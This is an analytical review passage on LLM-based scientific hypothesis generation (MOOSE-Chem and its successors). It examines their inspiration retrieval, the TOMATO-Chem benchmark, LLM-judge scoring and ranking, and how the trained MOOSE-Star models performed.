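SciMON looked for inspirations among citations and similar texts. Yang and colleagues avoid both because such papers are likely to be linked to the problem already or to add little to the background. They let the model choose the inspirations instead, and their prompt includes an example indicating that inspirations shouldn't be too similar to the background.

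MOOSE-Chem only works if the model can recognise a useful connection that is not in the literature. Yang and colleagues make what they call a "bold assumption" that a model trained on a vast number of papers may have learned pairs of ideas that belong together but that no scientist has connected. In support, they cite work on thermoelectric materials by Tshitoyan and colleagues, treating the application as the background and the recommended material as the inspiration.

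The precedent is less favourable to MOOSE-Chem's design than the paper suggests, because Tshitoyan and colleagues found their materials with a similarity search, after excluding the ones already linked to thermoelectrics. So similarity can reveal unnoticed links, at least between single words. The thermoelectric results don't show whether it works as well between whole abstracts.

### Drafting, criticism and ranking

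After choosing the papers, the program has the model combine each one separately with the background. Because the right combination may not be obvious, the model writes several drafts, each using the paper in a different way. It then criticises each draft for validness (roughly, whether the hypothesis is likely to be true), novelty, clarity and significance, and rewrites it. Finally, it merges the rewritten drafts into one hypothesis meant to combine their strengths. The example commands that Yang and colleagues published with their code use two drafts per paper and two rounds of rewriting.

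Yang and colleagues describe the drafting and merging of hypotheses in evolutionary terms. The drafts are "mutations", the "environment" eliminates the weaker versions, and the merger is a "recombination". The comparison is loose because they assume that a rewritten draft is better than the one it replaces, and nothing tests whether it is.

The model then rates each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on validness, novelty, significance and potential, and the program averages the four ratings. Potential means how good the hypothesis could become if someone added a key piece of methodology. Yang and colleagues include it because scientists will develop the ideas further. In the scoring prompt, they describe the model as a "diligent and harsh reviewer" who usually gives lower scores than others.

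A hypothesis earns a 5 for validness if it is a logical next step from current research with strong theoretical support, and a 5 for novelty if it could force chemists to overhaul existing theories. These criteria conflict, so few hypotheses could earn a 5 on both. Because the scores are averaged, a safe idea and a daring one can rank equally. The printed prompt also includes only the hypothesis, not the research question, so a draft that has strayed from the question doesn't directly lose points for it.

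Yang and colleagues kept the scoring simple because there are many hypotheses to rate. They accept that a language model may not be reliable enough to judge chemistry and treat its ratings as a rough first filter. These ratings are separate from the Matched Score, which compares a hypothesis with the published one. The program has no access to the published hypothesis while it runs.

Only the 15 highest-rated hypotheses go into the next round, because their number would otherwise multiply from round to round. For each one, the program searches for another inspiration, with both the background and the draft in the prompt, and then repeats the drafting and scoring. The default is three rounds, on the assumption that a chemistry hypothesis rarely needs more than three inspirations. A full run may take a few hours.

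Keeping only the top 15 can discard a hypothesis before it is complete, a risk the formula doesn't include. A hypothesis that needs three inspirations has only one of them after the first round, when it is ranked against others that may already be complete. If it ranks too low, the program drops it and never adds the other two.

### The benchmark

Three chemistry PhD students built the benchmark, TOMATO-Chem, from 51 papers that first appeared online in 2024. *Nature* and *Science* published 27 of them, other *Nature* journals published 20, and the remaining four came from other leading journals. Of these papers, 22 are in organic chemistry, 21 in polymer chemistry, five in analytical chemistry and three in inorganic chemistry. About 13 also belong to materials science.

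Yang and colleagues list what the chemists wrote down for each paper:

- the research question and a survey of existing methods, each in an ordinary and a strict version
- the titles of one to three earlier papers that supplied the inspirations, with reasons and a summary
- the hypothesis and the experiments
- the way the parts fit together, for example "background + inspiration 1 + inspiration 2 = hypothesis"

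The strict versions exist because the ordinary ones can reveal too much of the answer. Many of the hypotheses make fairly small changes to a method that a thorough survey would describe, and a well-chosen research question can hint at the hypothesis. Yang and colleagues note that real users may well supply such hints, so the ordinary version is fairly realistic. They used the strict version for the main tests to make the task harder and imitate a scientist who is new to the topic.

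The chemists then checked their work against a list of instructions. The question had to be general enough not to mention the inspiration, but specific enough to identify the research area. They also had to confirm that the background and inspirations together could logically lead to the hypothesis. If not, they might need to identify more inspirations.

That last check makes the benchmark a poor test of the assumption behind it. The chemists knew each paper's hypothesis and looked for parts that would combine to form it, so the 51 papers fit the formula by design. Success on them can show that a model can assemble a hypothesis from such parts, but not that most discoveries in chemistry happen this way or that the listed papers inspired the researchers.

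For the search, Yang and colleagues gathered the 3,000 most cited chemistry papers in *Nature*. They put the true inspirations for all 51 target papers, about 120 in total, into each test collection and filled the rest with random papers from the 3,000. In a collection of 300, about two in five papers are an inspiration for one of the target papers, but only one to three are inspirations for the question being tested. A chemist using the program on a new problem has no guarantee that the collection contains the right papers.

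### A worked example: the ruthenium electrode

In slides for a conference talk, Yang and colleagues divide the Wuhan paper on deuterium into a survey and three inspirations. According to the survey, the best existing methods are electrocatalytic, meaning that they use electricity and a catalyst. The inspirations are ruthenium as the catalyst, a nitrogen-doped electrode (one with a small amount of nitrogen added), and heavy water as the chemical solution. Following the formula, a first draft might propose a ruthenium catalyst, a second might add the nitrogen-doped electrode, and a third might add heavy water as the source of deuterium. The use of electricity is already in the background, so the model gets no credit for proposing it.

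For this run, the program had 300 papers, including two that the chemists had marked as true inspirations. The published account doesn't explain how two papers correspond to three inspirations, though perhaps one paper covers two of them.

The slides and the paper's appendix both misstate the research question as one about obtaining deuterium gas. But the generated hypothesis is about adding deuterium to aromatic rings, the stable ring-shaped molecules that the Wuhan group worked with, and it uses deuterium gas as an ingredient. A model asked only about making the gas would be unlikely to answer that way, so the question in the actual prompt was probably closer to the real one.

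| | Published hypothesis | Generated hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction | Adds deuterium to aromatic rings, including rings with atoms other than carbon | The same, and at chosen positions |
| Catalyst | Nitrogen-doped ruthenium electrode | Ruthenium particles 2 to 4 nanometres across, in graphene with 12–14% nitrogen |
| Source of deuterium | Heavy water | Heavy water and deuterium gas |
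| Membranes | None | Palladium-coated ion-exchange membranes, with palladium 5 micrometres thick |
| Control | None | Machine learning that adjusts the conditions in real time, plus a set range of voltages |

The generated version is much more detailed, but the detail is not evidence of a better idea. It gives no reason for the graphene to contain 12–14% nitrogen, for example. Yang and colleagues observe elsewhere in the paper that repeated feedback on clarity can make generated hypotheses more detailed than the published ones, which may explain the figures here.

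The chemist rated the hypothesis 3, which means that it uses two of the key points in a similar way but not all of them. The two points were the ruthenium and the use of heavy water in an electrocatalytic system. The chemist's main objection was that the hypothesis doesn't explain how deuterium attaches to the ruthenium, which is essential for understanding the reaction. The chemist did not mention the membranes or the machine learning, but called the nitrogen level "highly suggestive" and thought it deserved further study.

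A score of 3 looks slightly harsh by the wording of the scale. Nitrogen doping was one of the three inspirations and also appears in the generated hypothesis. Counting it as a third key point would have raised the score to 4 or 5, depending on whether the additions had obvious flaws. The mechanism missing from the generated hypothesis is also missing from the benchmark's statement of the published one. The chemist may have judged that nitrogen in the graphene differs from nitrogen in a ruthenium electrode, but the written reasons don't include this.

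The example also casts doubt on the idea that inspirations are previously unconnected with the background, because chemists already knew a good deal about combining these ingredients. *Highly selective hydrogenation of arenes using nanostructured ruthenium catalysts* (2016) describes using fine ruthenium particles, in contact with a carbon–nitrogen material, to add ordinary hydrogen to aromatic rings. In *Mild, Selective Ru‐Catalyzed Deuteration Using D2O as a Deuterium Source* (2019), Eisele, Ullwer and colleagues used a dissolved ruthenium compound and heavy water to swap hydrogen atoms for deuterium in organic molecules. Both methods differ from the Wuhan method, since the 2016 catalyst worked with ordinary hydrogen, and Eisele and colleagues replaced hydrogen atoms instead of adding deuterium across a ring. According to Wuhan University, there was still no general way to add deuterium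 to aromatic rings.

Both papers appeared years before GPT-4o's training data ended, and the generated catalyst resembles the 2016 one at least as much as it resembles the Wuhan electrode. This doesn't prove that the model drew on either paper, but a model that had learned from both would need a smaller step than the one from layered logistic regression to the chain rule. Yang and colleagues' assumption allows for such cases, since an inspiration can already be known to be related to the background as long as nobody has used it in the same way. This exception makes the assumption easier to defend but weakens the claim that the model finds links nobody had seen.

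The palladium was also a plausible addition. *Boosted high-throughput D⁺ transfer from D₂O to unsaturated bonds via Pdδ+ cathode* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an electrical cell that uses palladium on nitrogen-doped carbon to take deuterium from heavy water and add it to organic molecules. This shows that chemists had a use for palladium in this kind of reaction, but it doesn't confirm the model's design, because the cell's palladium is part of the electrode, while the generated hypothesis has it coating a membrane. Adding palladium also could not raise the hypothesis's match with the Wuhan paper.

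## What the MOOSE-Chem results show

Yang and colleagues tested the three steps of MOOSE-Chem separately, then ran the whole program. GPT-4o did very well at finding inspirations, fairly well at writing a hypothesis from them when it had the right papers, and poorly at ranking the results.

### Finding the inspirations

The hit ratio is the share of a target paper's true inspirations that survive the selection, averaged here over the 51 target papers. From a collection of 300 papers, GPT-4o selected 12 (4%) in two passes, with a hit ratio of 83.7%. Choosing 12 papers at random would give a hit ratio of 4% on average, so GPT-4o did about 21 times better than chance.

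| Papers in the collection | Top 20% | Top 4% | Top 0.8% | Top 0.16% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 92.8% | 76.8% | 61.4% | – |
| 300 | 96.7% | 83.7% | 60.8% | – |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 88.9% | 69.0% | 46.7% |
| 3,000 | 95.8% | 86.9% | 70.6% | 52.0% |

Yang and colleagues label the last column 0.016%, but four passes that each keep a fifth of the papers leave 0.16%.

GPT-4o got worse at selecting papers as the collection grew, but slowly. When it keeps three papers from each window of 15, the collections of 150, 300 and 1,000 are all eventually reduced to three papers, with hit ratios of 61.4%, 60.8% and 46.7%. The larger collections have higher hit ratios for the top 4%, but that comparison is less fair because the top 4% of 3,000 papers is 120 papers, while the top 4% of 150 is only six.

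Taking the number of remaining papers into account also weakens a minor conclusion of the paper, that GPT-4o chooses better from smaller windows. With windows of 60, one pass through the 300 papers left 15 papers and 71.6% of the true inspirations. With windows of 15, two passes left only 12 papers but 83.7% of the inspirations. However, further passes narrowed the collection to three papers for every window size from 10 to 60, leaving between 53.9% and 60.8% of the inspirations. Windows of 10 did slightly worse than windows of 15.

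Leaving out the survey of existing methods lowered the hit ratio for the top 4% from 83.7% to 77.8%.

Yang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o on this step. *ResearchBench* (2025) describes a larger benchmark built on the same idea. It compares several models and finds that retrieval improves quickly with model size up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and levels off at around 70 billion.

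### How much could topical similarity explain?

A hit ratio of 83.7% is impressive only if the wrong papers were plausible choices. Most of them were random chemistry papers from *Nature* or inspirations for other questions. Someone looking for ways to add deuterium to aromatic rings could rule out many of them from the title alone, and an embedding search might rule out the same ones.

Yang and colleagues don't report hit ratios for a similarity search on the same collections, which would be the obvious comparison. They also replaced the similarity search in SciMON, one of their baselines, with MOOSE-Chem's retrieval method.

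Later work suggests that a model's accuracy depends heavily on which wrong papers are included. Yang and Bing trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the one true inspiration out of 15 papers. It was right 78.6% of the time when all the wrong papers were random, and 54.4% of the time when about a third of them resembled the true one. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. *ResearchBench* likewise reports that models select wrong papers more often when those papers are closer in topic. The MOOSE-Chem collections are much more like the easier version of this test, in which all the wrong papers are random.

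*TCA-SIR* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2026) provides the nearest thing to an embedding baseline. It compared retrieval methods on 240 *ResearchBench* questions from 12 fields. Each question came with 75 papers, including two or three true inspirations and wrong papers at several topical distances. All the methods used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o.

| Method | True inspirations in the top 3 of 75 | In the top 15 |
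| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 4% | 20% |
| Similarity between abstract summaries, two versions | 26% and 29% | 69% |
| MOOSE-Chem's prompt | 37% | 75% |

In the similarity methods, Llama describes the problem and each paper at four levels of abstraction, and a program compares the embeddings of those descriptions. The more abstract descriptions leave out much of the topic, so this is not plain topical similarity. The embeddings come from Llama's internal states, and a model built for search might do better. Even so, similarity did about seven times as well as chance, compared with nine times for MOOSE-Chem's prompt.

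However, one MOOSE-Chem result suggests that GPT-4o was doing more than matching topics. The ordinary version of the background sometimes hints at the inspiration, which should help a similarity search, but with that version GPT-4o's hit ratio fell from 83.7% to 80.1%. Yang and colleagues think this is because their prompt discourages papers that are too close to the background. The result is weak evidence, because the drop is equivalent to missing everything for about two of the 51 questions. Taking these results together, I think that similarity accounts for much of the hit ratio and that nobody has yet measured how much.

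### Do models hold associations that no scientist has noticed?

Yang and colleagues say the hit ratio makes it plausible that models have learned useful connections no scientist has made, which they call a "bold assumption". *ResearchBench* goes further and says that models probably do well because training captured "latent cross-domain associations not recognized by scientists".

A rediscovery test can't show this. The scientists who wrote each target paper had connected its true inspirations with the problem. Many of them must have done so well before the paper appeared in 2024, and possibly before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. A hit could show at most that the model made a connection before anyone had published it.

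Even that weaker claim needs a check that Yang and colleagues didn't make. Swanson checked that no citations linked the fish oil and Raynaud's literatures. A similar search of the literature up to October 2023, for each of the roughly 120 inspirations, would show how many of the connections had not yet been made. The earlier work with ruthenium and heavy water suggests that some had been. Given the cutoff date, GPT-4o's training data is unlikely to include the target papers, but it probably includes much of the work that led up to them.

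### The Matched Score

To score the hypotheses themselves, Yang and colleagues compare each one with the published hypothesis and a list of its key points. The Matched Score works like this:

| Score | Key points of the published hypothesis |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Covers all of them and uses them similarly, with no obviously flawed additions |
| 4 | Covers all of them, or at least three, and uses them similarly, but with obviously flawed additions |
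| 3 | Covers at least two and uses them similarly, but not all |
| 2 | Covers at least one and uses it similarly, but not all |
| 1 | Covers at least one but uses it differently |
| 0 | Covers none |

The same score can mean different things for different papers. If a published hypothesis has only one key point, a generated hypothesis that covers it gets a 4 or a 5. If there are four key points, covering two of them gets a 3. The LLM judge is also instructed to count a point that is covered implicitly or by a "very related" concept. Below a score of 4, additions aren't penalized, so a long hypothesis that mentions many techniques has more chances to match a key point and little risk of a lower score.

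### With and without the right papers

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the program only the true inspirations for each question, so it was certain to process all of them before finishing. GPT-4o scored every hypothesis, and two chemistry PhD students then scored the two it rated highest for each question.

The more realistic run started from the strict background and a collection of 300 papers, from which the program chose 12. This time, the chemists scored the four hypotheses that GPT-4o had rated highest for each question. The table shows how many of the 51 questions received each score, counting only the best-scoring hypothesis for each question.

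| Best score | True inspirations given, GPT-4o's scores | True inspirations given, experts' scores | Realistic run, experts' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 28 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With the right papers, experts gave the best hypothesis at least a 3 on 43 of the 51 questions. That is good evidence that GPT-4o can often work out how a few given ideas fit together. In the realistic run, the number fell to 21. Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that the program "can rediscover many hypotheses with very high similarity" to the published ones. They count a 3 as very high because a hypothesis with that score covers two main innovations of a paper in a leading journal, but it also misses at least one.

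GPT-4o scored the two runs almost equally, while the experts scored the realistic run much lower. The best scores GPT-4o gave averaged 4.06 with the true inspirations and 4.02 in the realistic run, compared with 3.39 and 2.06 for the experts. The experts saw only a few hypotheses per question and may have missed some good ones, but that limit applied to both runs.

The drop occurred even though the hit ratio was high, with most of the true inspirations among the 12 papers. A shortlist with two true inspirations also has ten other papers, and the true ones aren't marked. In a separate experiment on ranking, also with 300 papers, only 302 of 7,659 hypotheses used two true inspirations, and none used three. Target papers have more than two inspirations on average, so the program very rarely combined all of a paper's inspirations in one hypothesis.

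### How far the judges agree

Yang and colleagues compared 392 of GPT-4o's scores with the experts'. The scores were identical in 34.5% of cases and within one point of each other in 54.2%, so almost half were at least two points apart. They call this "medium to high consistency", but two judges who picked scores from 0 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time.

GPT-4o's scores were usually one or two points higher than the chemists'. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o can usually relate a hypothesis to the published one in some way, and its explanation is usually not wrong, but the chemists often found the hypothesis too unclear to convey the idea to a scientist. The sampling also widens the gap, because the chemists scored hypotheses that GPT-4o had rated highly, and such a sample will include many that it overrated.

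The chemists agreed more with each other. A third expert checked 48 of the scores, giving the same score 43.8% of the time and a score within one point 85.4% of the time. If this expert could see the original scores, the real agreement may be lower.

Other LLM judges also differed in how high they scored the hypotheses. When the program had the true inspirations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the top score of 5 on 33 questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20, while the experts gave it on nine.

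### A generous match: the hydrogel

Even an expert can give a 4 to a hypothesis that only loosely resembles the published one. One target paper describes a flexible thermogalvanic device, which uses chemical reactions at its electrodes to turn a temperature difference into electricity. The published hypothesis is that adding guanidine sulfate to a poly(vinyl alcohol) hydrogel, and freezing the gel in one direction to create aligned channels, will make the device both strong and efficient, with an efficiency above 8% of the thermodynamic maximum.

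MOOSE-Chem proposed a layered hydrogel, also of poly(vinyl alcohol), made by freeze-casting and salting-out. It chose the ions using the Hofmeister series, which ranks ions by how strongly they drive proteins and similar molecules out of solution. The hypothesis describes magnesium and lithium as "uniquely potent" and also includes molecular simulations, bioinformatics and a range of ion concentrations.

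The chemist gave the hypothesis a 4. Freeze-casting is a fair match for directional freezing, but the credit for the salt is harder to defend. The chemist reasoned that sulfate is an important member of the Hofmeister series, so mentioning the series aligns with using guanidine sulfate. But the series includes many common ions, and a researcher who read the hypothesis would be led to try magnesium and lithium, which the chemist called "problematic", rather than guanidine sulfate. This appears to be one of only two 4s in the realistic run.

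In other cases the chemists were stricter than the scale. One generated hypothesis proposed the right metal, rhodium, for a reaction that joins three molecules into a ring, and correctly linked the product's handedness to the geometry of the molecules attached to the metal. The chemist gave it a 3 and said it would have scored higher without its mixture of solvents, which the real study had not used. Under the scale's wording, an addition should lower the score only if it is obviously flawed, not merely because the paper doesn't mention it. With only one example each way, it's hard to say whether the experts' scores are too high or too low overall, but a one-point difference between two hypotheses doesn't mean much.

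### Comparison with earlier systems

Yang and colleagues ran SciMON, MOOSE and the method of Qi and colleagues on the same benchmark. "Best" is the highest score among the hypotheses for a question, and "average" is their mean score. Both are then averaged over the 51 questions.

| Method | GPT-4o: best | GPT-4o: average | Gemini: best | Gemini: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciMON | 2.549 | 2.281 | 2.980 | 2.618 |
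| Qi and colleagues | 2.686 | 2.356 | 2.216 | 1.846 |
| MOOSE | 2.882 | 2.464 | 3.039 | 2.690 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 4.020 | 2.564 | 3.686 | 2.443 |

MOOSE-Chem's best hypotheses score well above the other systems' when judged by GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude. Its average hypothesis scores only a tenth of a point higher than MOOSE's according to GPT-4o, and lower than MOOSE's and SciMON's according to Gemini. So its lead comes mostly from its best hypotheses, and a program that writes more hypotheses, or more varied ones, will tend to get a higher top score even if its hypotheses are no better on average.

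Yang and colleagues' ablations, which removed one part of the program at a time, fit this explanation. Without the step that drafts several versions and merges them, GPT-4o's best score fell to 3.765 but its average rose to 2.730. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for versions that differ from the previous ones produces many that don't make much sense. Limiting the program to one inspiration lowered the best score to 3.588 and the average to 2.452, so searching for further inspirations seems to improve both.

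An outside comparison gives better evidence that MOOSE-Chem has a real advantage. Babaei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAIL*, presented a rival system and reran the older ones on the same 51 papers with GPT-4o. They ran each method ten times per question and took one final hypothesis from each run, so every method had the same number of entries. An LLM judge scored how well each entry matched the published hypothesis's main idea and its main points. MOOSE-Chem averaged 3.15 for the main idea, compared with 2.52 for MOOSE and lower scores for SciMON and the method of Qi and colleagues. On the main points, it averaged 2.14, compared with 1.85 for MOOSE. MOOSE-Chem still works through many more candidates within each run, but it has to choose among them without access to the published hypothesis, as it would in real use.

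None of these comparisons with earlier systems includes expert scores, and an LLM judge's errors may favour some styles of hypothesis over others.

### What 150 tries can do

The ranking experiment produced 7,659 hypotheses for the 51 questions, or about 150 per question. With that many tries, a program is likely to succeed at least once even if each try has only a small chance. If each hypothesis had a 2% chance of matching the published one, and the tries were independent, the chance that all 150 would miss is 0.98^150, or about 0.05. The program would therefore produce at least one match about 95% of the time.

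A chance of 2% is close to the actual rate. GPT-4o gave a 5 to 210 of the 7,659 hypotheses, or 2.7%. But the tries are far from independent, because the same model wrote all the hypotheses for a question from the same background and shortlist, and later ones build on earlier ones. If 150 related hypotheses count as only 15 independent tries, the chance of at least one match falls to 26%. Nobody has measured the true figure for MOOSE-Chem.

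The effect appears with far fewer tries. In the rerun by Babaei and colleagues, the best of MOOSE-Chem's ten entries averaged 4.01 for the main idea and 3.56 for the main points, compared with 3.15 and 2.14 for a single entry. They describe the best-of-ten score as a maximum taken after the fact and use the single-entry average as their main result.

Yang and colleagues chose the best hypotheses by comparing them with the published answer. This is a reasonable test of whether the program can produce a match at all. But a chemist with an unsolved problem has no answer to compare with, and has to rely on the program's own ranking or read all 150 hypotheses.

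### The program's own ranking

To test the program's ranking, Yang and colleagues grouped the hypotheses by Matched Score. They report each group's average position as a fraction of the list, where a number near 0 is the top and 1 is the bottom.

| Matched Score from GPT-4o | Number of hypotheses | Average position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 210 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 404 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 427 | 0.501 |
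| 1 | 29 | 0.436 |
| 0 | 102 | 0.501 |
| No true inspiration used | 6,451 | 0.503 |

Hypotheses with a full match ranked about 73rd out of 150 on average, almost exactly where a random order would put them. Those with a score of 1 ranked higher. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model has "a certain ability" to rank good hypotheses higher but are unsure how significant it is. They add that some hypotheses written without a true inspiration may also be good, which would make the differences less clear.

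The ranking looks slightly better when Yang and colleagues group the hypotheses by the number of true inspirations used. The average position was 0.411 for those with two, 0.474 for those with one and 0.521 for those with none. However, this count puts 4,899 hypotheses in the group with none, while the table above puts 6,451 there. Both sets of counts add up to 7,659, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

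Yang and colleagues also had the program rate the 51 published hypotheses alongside its own. The published ones averaged 0.65, below most of the generated ones, and scored 0.75 for validness alone. Yang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the model may be bad at ranking, the generated hypotheses may include claims of their own novelty and significance, they may contain more detail, or they may actually be better. The last is hard to believe for validness, because the published hypotheses had experimental support good enough for a leading journal, while nobody had tested the generated ones. More likely, the model gives higher scores to detail and confident wording.

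The program also relies on these ratings between rounds, so a ranking that is close to random will often discard a promising draft.

### Low scores and good ideas

Yang and colleagues argue that a hypothesis with a low score may still be good even though it doesn't match the published one. In one of their experiments, removing the feedback on significance slightly improved the match with the published hypotheses, as judged by Claude. They suggest that asking a model for more significant ideas moves those ideas further from existing work, and so from the target paper, without necessarily making them worse.

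MOOSE-Chem also argues that a model has to hallucinate, or state things that have no basis, to produce a new hypothesis, since a new hypothesis is by definition something that nobody has observed, and that the aim should be to make the model's inventions more likely to be valid. That is fair, but it makes the weak ranking a bigger problem, since the program then needs some way to tell a good invention from a bad one.

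The reply also doesn't show that a low score is a success, because it leaves open whether the unmatched hypotheses are any good. Babaei and colleagues provide a little evidence on that question. They asked an organic chemist to rate hypotheses from MOOSE-Chem and their own system without knowing which system had produced each one. On scales from 0 to 2, MOOSE-Chem averaged 1.36 for chemical plausibility, where 1 means speculative but not ruled out and 2 means strongly consistent with known chemistry. It averaged 1.20 for feasibility, where 1 means that a test would need careful optimisation, special reagents or advanced equipment.

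## MOOSE-Chem2 and MOOSE-Star: more detailed hypotheses and trained models

MOOSE-Chem's hypotheses often lack details a chemist would need to run the experiment, and the system relies on a general-purpose model not trained for the task. Zonglin Yang worked on both problems in later projects. MOOSE-Chem2 adds detail to a rough hypothesis, and MOOSE-Star trains a model on the separate steps of building a hypothesis.

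### From a rough idea to an experiment

In *MOOSE-Chem2* (2025), Yang and colleagues start with a rough hypothesis and have a language model add, change or delete details until the hypothesis describes an experiment. There are too many combinations of details to try them all. Choosing five details from only 20 candidates gives 15,504 possible sets, and in practice the model has no list of candidates and has to generate them as it goes.

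The program therefore works through five levels of increasing detail, from the reaction mechanism to experimental conditions such as concentrations and temperatures. The model proposes a change, compares the new version with the current one and keeps the one it rates higher. A search ends after three steps without an improvement, and the program merges the results of three searches. The process can take from a few hundred to a thousand steps.

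Yang and colleagues picture the possible hypotheses as a landscape in which the height of each point is the model's own rating of that hypothesis. In conference slides on the project, Yang defines a model's "upper limit" as the hypothesis it would rate highest out of all those it could write. The program searches for a hypothesis as close as possible to this highest peak.

A small change to a hypothesis, such as a different temperature, can sharply alter the model's evaluation of it, so a search that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck at a local optimum. Working in levels smooths out these changes. If the model compares two catalysts before choosing any other details, its evaluation of each is roughly an average over all the experiments that could use it, so a good catalyst is less likely to lose because of one badly chosen temperature.

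All of this helps the program find hypotheses that the model rates highly, which aren't necessarily good. In MOOSE-Chem, GPT-4o's ratings had barely separated matching hypotheses from the rest. In one MOOSE-Chem2 case study, the winning hypothesis involved heating azides to 95–105 °C, which the expert considered unfeasible because azides can explode.

### How many details it recovered

Yang and colleagues tested the program on 51 chemistry papers, using GPT-4o-mini. The rough hypothesis came from the target paper, so the model had the main idea and only had to fill in the rest. They measured both lenient ("soft") and strict ("hard") recall, the share of details in the published hypothesis that also appear in the generated one.

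| Method | Soft recall | Hard recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy search, without levels | 16.6% | 9.9% |
| Greedy search with self-consistency (several runs combined) | 31.5% | 17.7% |
| Hierarchical search | 40.4% | 23.0% |

About 60% of the improvement over a single greedy search came from combining runs, and the rest came with the levels.

The scoring counts a different solvent or temperature as a miss, even though it might work just as well. The hierarchical search also did not improve novelty, winning 42% of comparisons with the self-consistency version and losing 50%. Experts ranked the hypotheses too, but they could see the published answer, so they may have been rewarding resemblance to it. The results are decent evidence that the program can fill in more of a published method once it has the idea, but they show little about whether its other suggestions would work.

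### Why train on the steps?

Yang and Bing argue that training a model to go directly from background to hypothesis is "mathematically intractable" because the model would have to find all the inspirations at once. With three inspirations drawn from 10 million papers, there are 10²¹ possible sequences.

But that number counts the combinations of papers a search might have to try, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't try any. It adjusts a model to make the published text more probable. Direct training of this kind is possible, though it may not produce good ideas. Qi and colleagues had already fine-tuned a model this way in 2023, and evaluators rated its output poorly. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also trains a model to go straight from a research goal to an idea, then uses reinforcement learning to favour ideas that a second model predicts will be highly cited.

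The more convincing argument is about reasoning. Yang and Bing want the model to write out the reasoning that leads to a hypothesis, so they need examples of reasoning that reaches the correct hypothesis. A model given only the background rarely produces such an example.

MOOSE-Star therefore turns the two parts of MOOSE-Chem's decomposition formula into training tasks. In the first, the model picks the true inspiration out of 15 papers. In the second, it gets the true inspiration and writes the part of the hypothesis that depends on it. A 32-billion-parameter model attempts both tasks, and its successful attempts become training examples for a 7-billion-parameter model.

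The data comes from 108,717 open-access papers in biology, chemistry, medicine, medical imaging, psychology and cognitive science. Papers from January 2020 to September 2025 are used for training, and those from October 2025 for testing. Language models split each paper into background, inspirations and hypothesis, which took about 38,400 GPU hours. An automated check then removed papers whose background and inspirations did not logically lead to the hypothesis, so the remaining papers fit the formula by design, as in the chemists' smaller benchmark.

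### Searching a tree of papers

Even when the model looks for one inspiration at a time, reading every paper is slow. Yang and Bing therefore group similar papers into clusters of up to 15, then group those clusters in the same way until they form a tree with a single root. The model starts at the root and chooses the most promising branch at each level. If a branch starts to look poor, the model can go back to one it passed over.

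Suppose the collection has 225 papers and the hypothesis needs two inspirations:

- Searching for both at once means considering 225 × 225 = 50,625 ordered pairs.
- Searching for one at a time means considering 225 papers twice, or 450 in total. If the model reads 15 at a time and then compares the 15 winners, that takes 16 calls per inspiration, or 32.
- With a tree, the model chooses one of 15 clusters and then one of the 15 papers in it. That takes two calls per inspiration, or four.

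If the model reads everything, a collection 15 times as large needs about 15 times as many calls. With a tree, growth is logarithmic, so the larger collection needs only one more call per inspiration. Six correct choices would be enough to find an inspiration among 10 million papers.

However, every choice in the tree search has to be correct. On a test collection of 3,035 papers, a perfect search would need three calls, but the actual search took 68 on average, compared with 218 for reading everything.

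The search also proposed the true inspiration only 813th on average, so a user who didn't know which paper was right would have to try a hypothesis with each of the 812 before it. Giving the model a statement of what to look for lowered the average to 743rd at best, and Yang and Bing derived that statement from the published hypothesis.

### Working from a nearly right paper

The search would be easier if the model could use a paper close to the true inspiration instead of the true inspiration itself. Yang and Bing call this bounded composition. In the example above, if any paper in the right cluster were close enough, the model could stop after one call instead of two.

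To train for this, the researchers replaced the true inspiration with similar papers and had the larger model write hypotheses from those. They kept the hypotheses that still matched the published one, preferring those based on the least similar papers. The trained model therefore learns to recover an idea that is missing from the paper it is given.

Training only partly makes up for a search that misses the true inspiration. The final model scored 5.02 out of 12 for its match with the published text when given the true inspiration, 3.37 with the closest substitutes, and 2.78 with the most distant ones. The untrained model scored 2.00 with the most distant ones, so training helped, but even a near miss in the search still lowers the score substantially.

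### What the training achieved

On the 15-paper task, the small model improved from 28.4% to 54.4%, close to the 54.9% of Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model that was only prompted. The small model did this well partly because the test's wrong papers came from the same procedure as those in its training data. When the wrong papers were all random, it scored 79%, below Gemini 3 Pro (85%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (91%).

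Training improved hypothesis writing less, raising the score from 4.05 to 5.02. Without special training, GPT-4o-mini scored 5.18 and GPT-5.4 scored 7.82. Yang and Bing suggest that choosing inspirations mostly draws on associations the model already has, whereas writing the hypothesis depends more on its general scientific ability.

A generated hypothesis earns up to four points each for its motivation, mechanism and method, depending on how much of the published content it covers. Wrong content is treated the same as missing content. In one example from the scoring instructions, a hypothesis loses points for testing a program with three-fold cross-validation when the paper used five-fold, a routine choice about how to divide the data. The same scoring determined which attempts became training examples, so the model learned to reproduce such choices along with the ideas.

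A hypothesis can also score highly despite a serious error. One target paper found that the protein TREM2 hinders recovery from spinal cord injury, and that removing it helps another protein, TFEB, switch on repairs in the injured tissue's immune cells. The search ranked the two true inspirations 12th and 1st out of 3,035, and GPT-5.4 wrote the hypothesis. It correctly gave TFEB a central role but reversed the paper's main finding, suggesting that TREM2 helps TFEB and that cells without TREM2 would do worse. That part of the hypothesis still scored 12 out of 12, because its reference text covered TFEB but not the direction of TREM2's effect.

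### Against brute force

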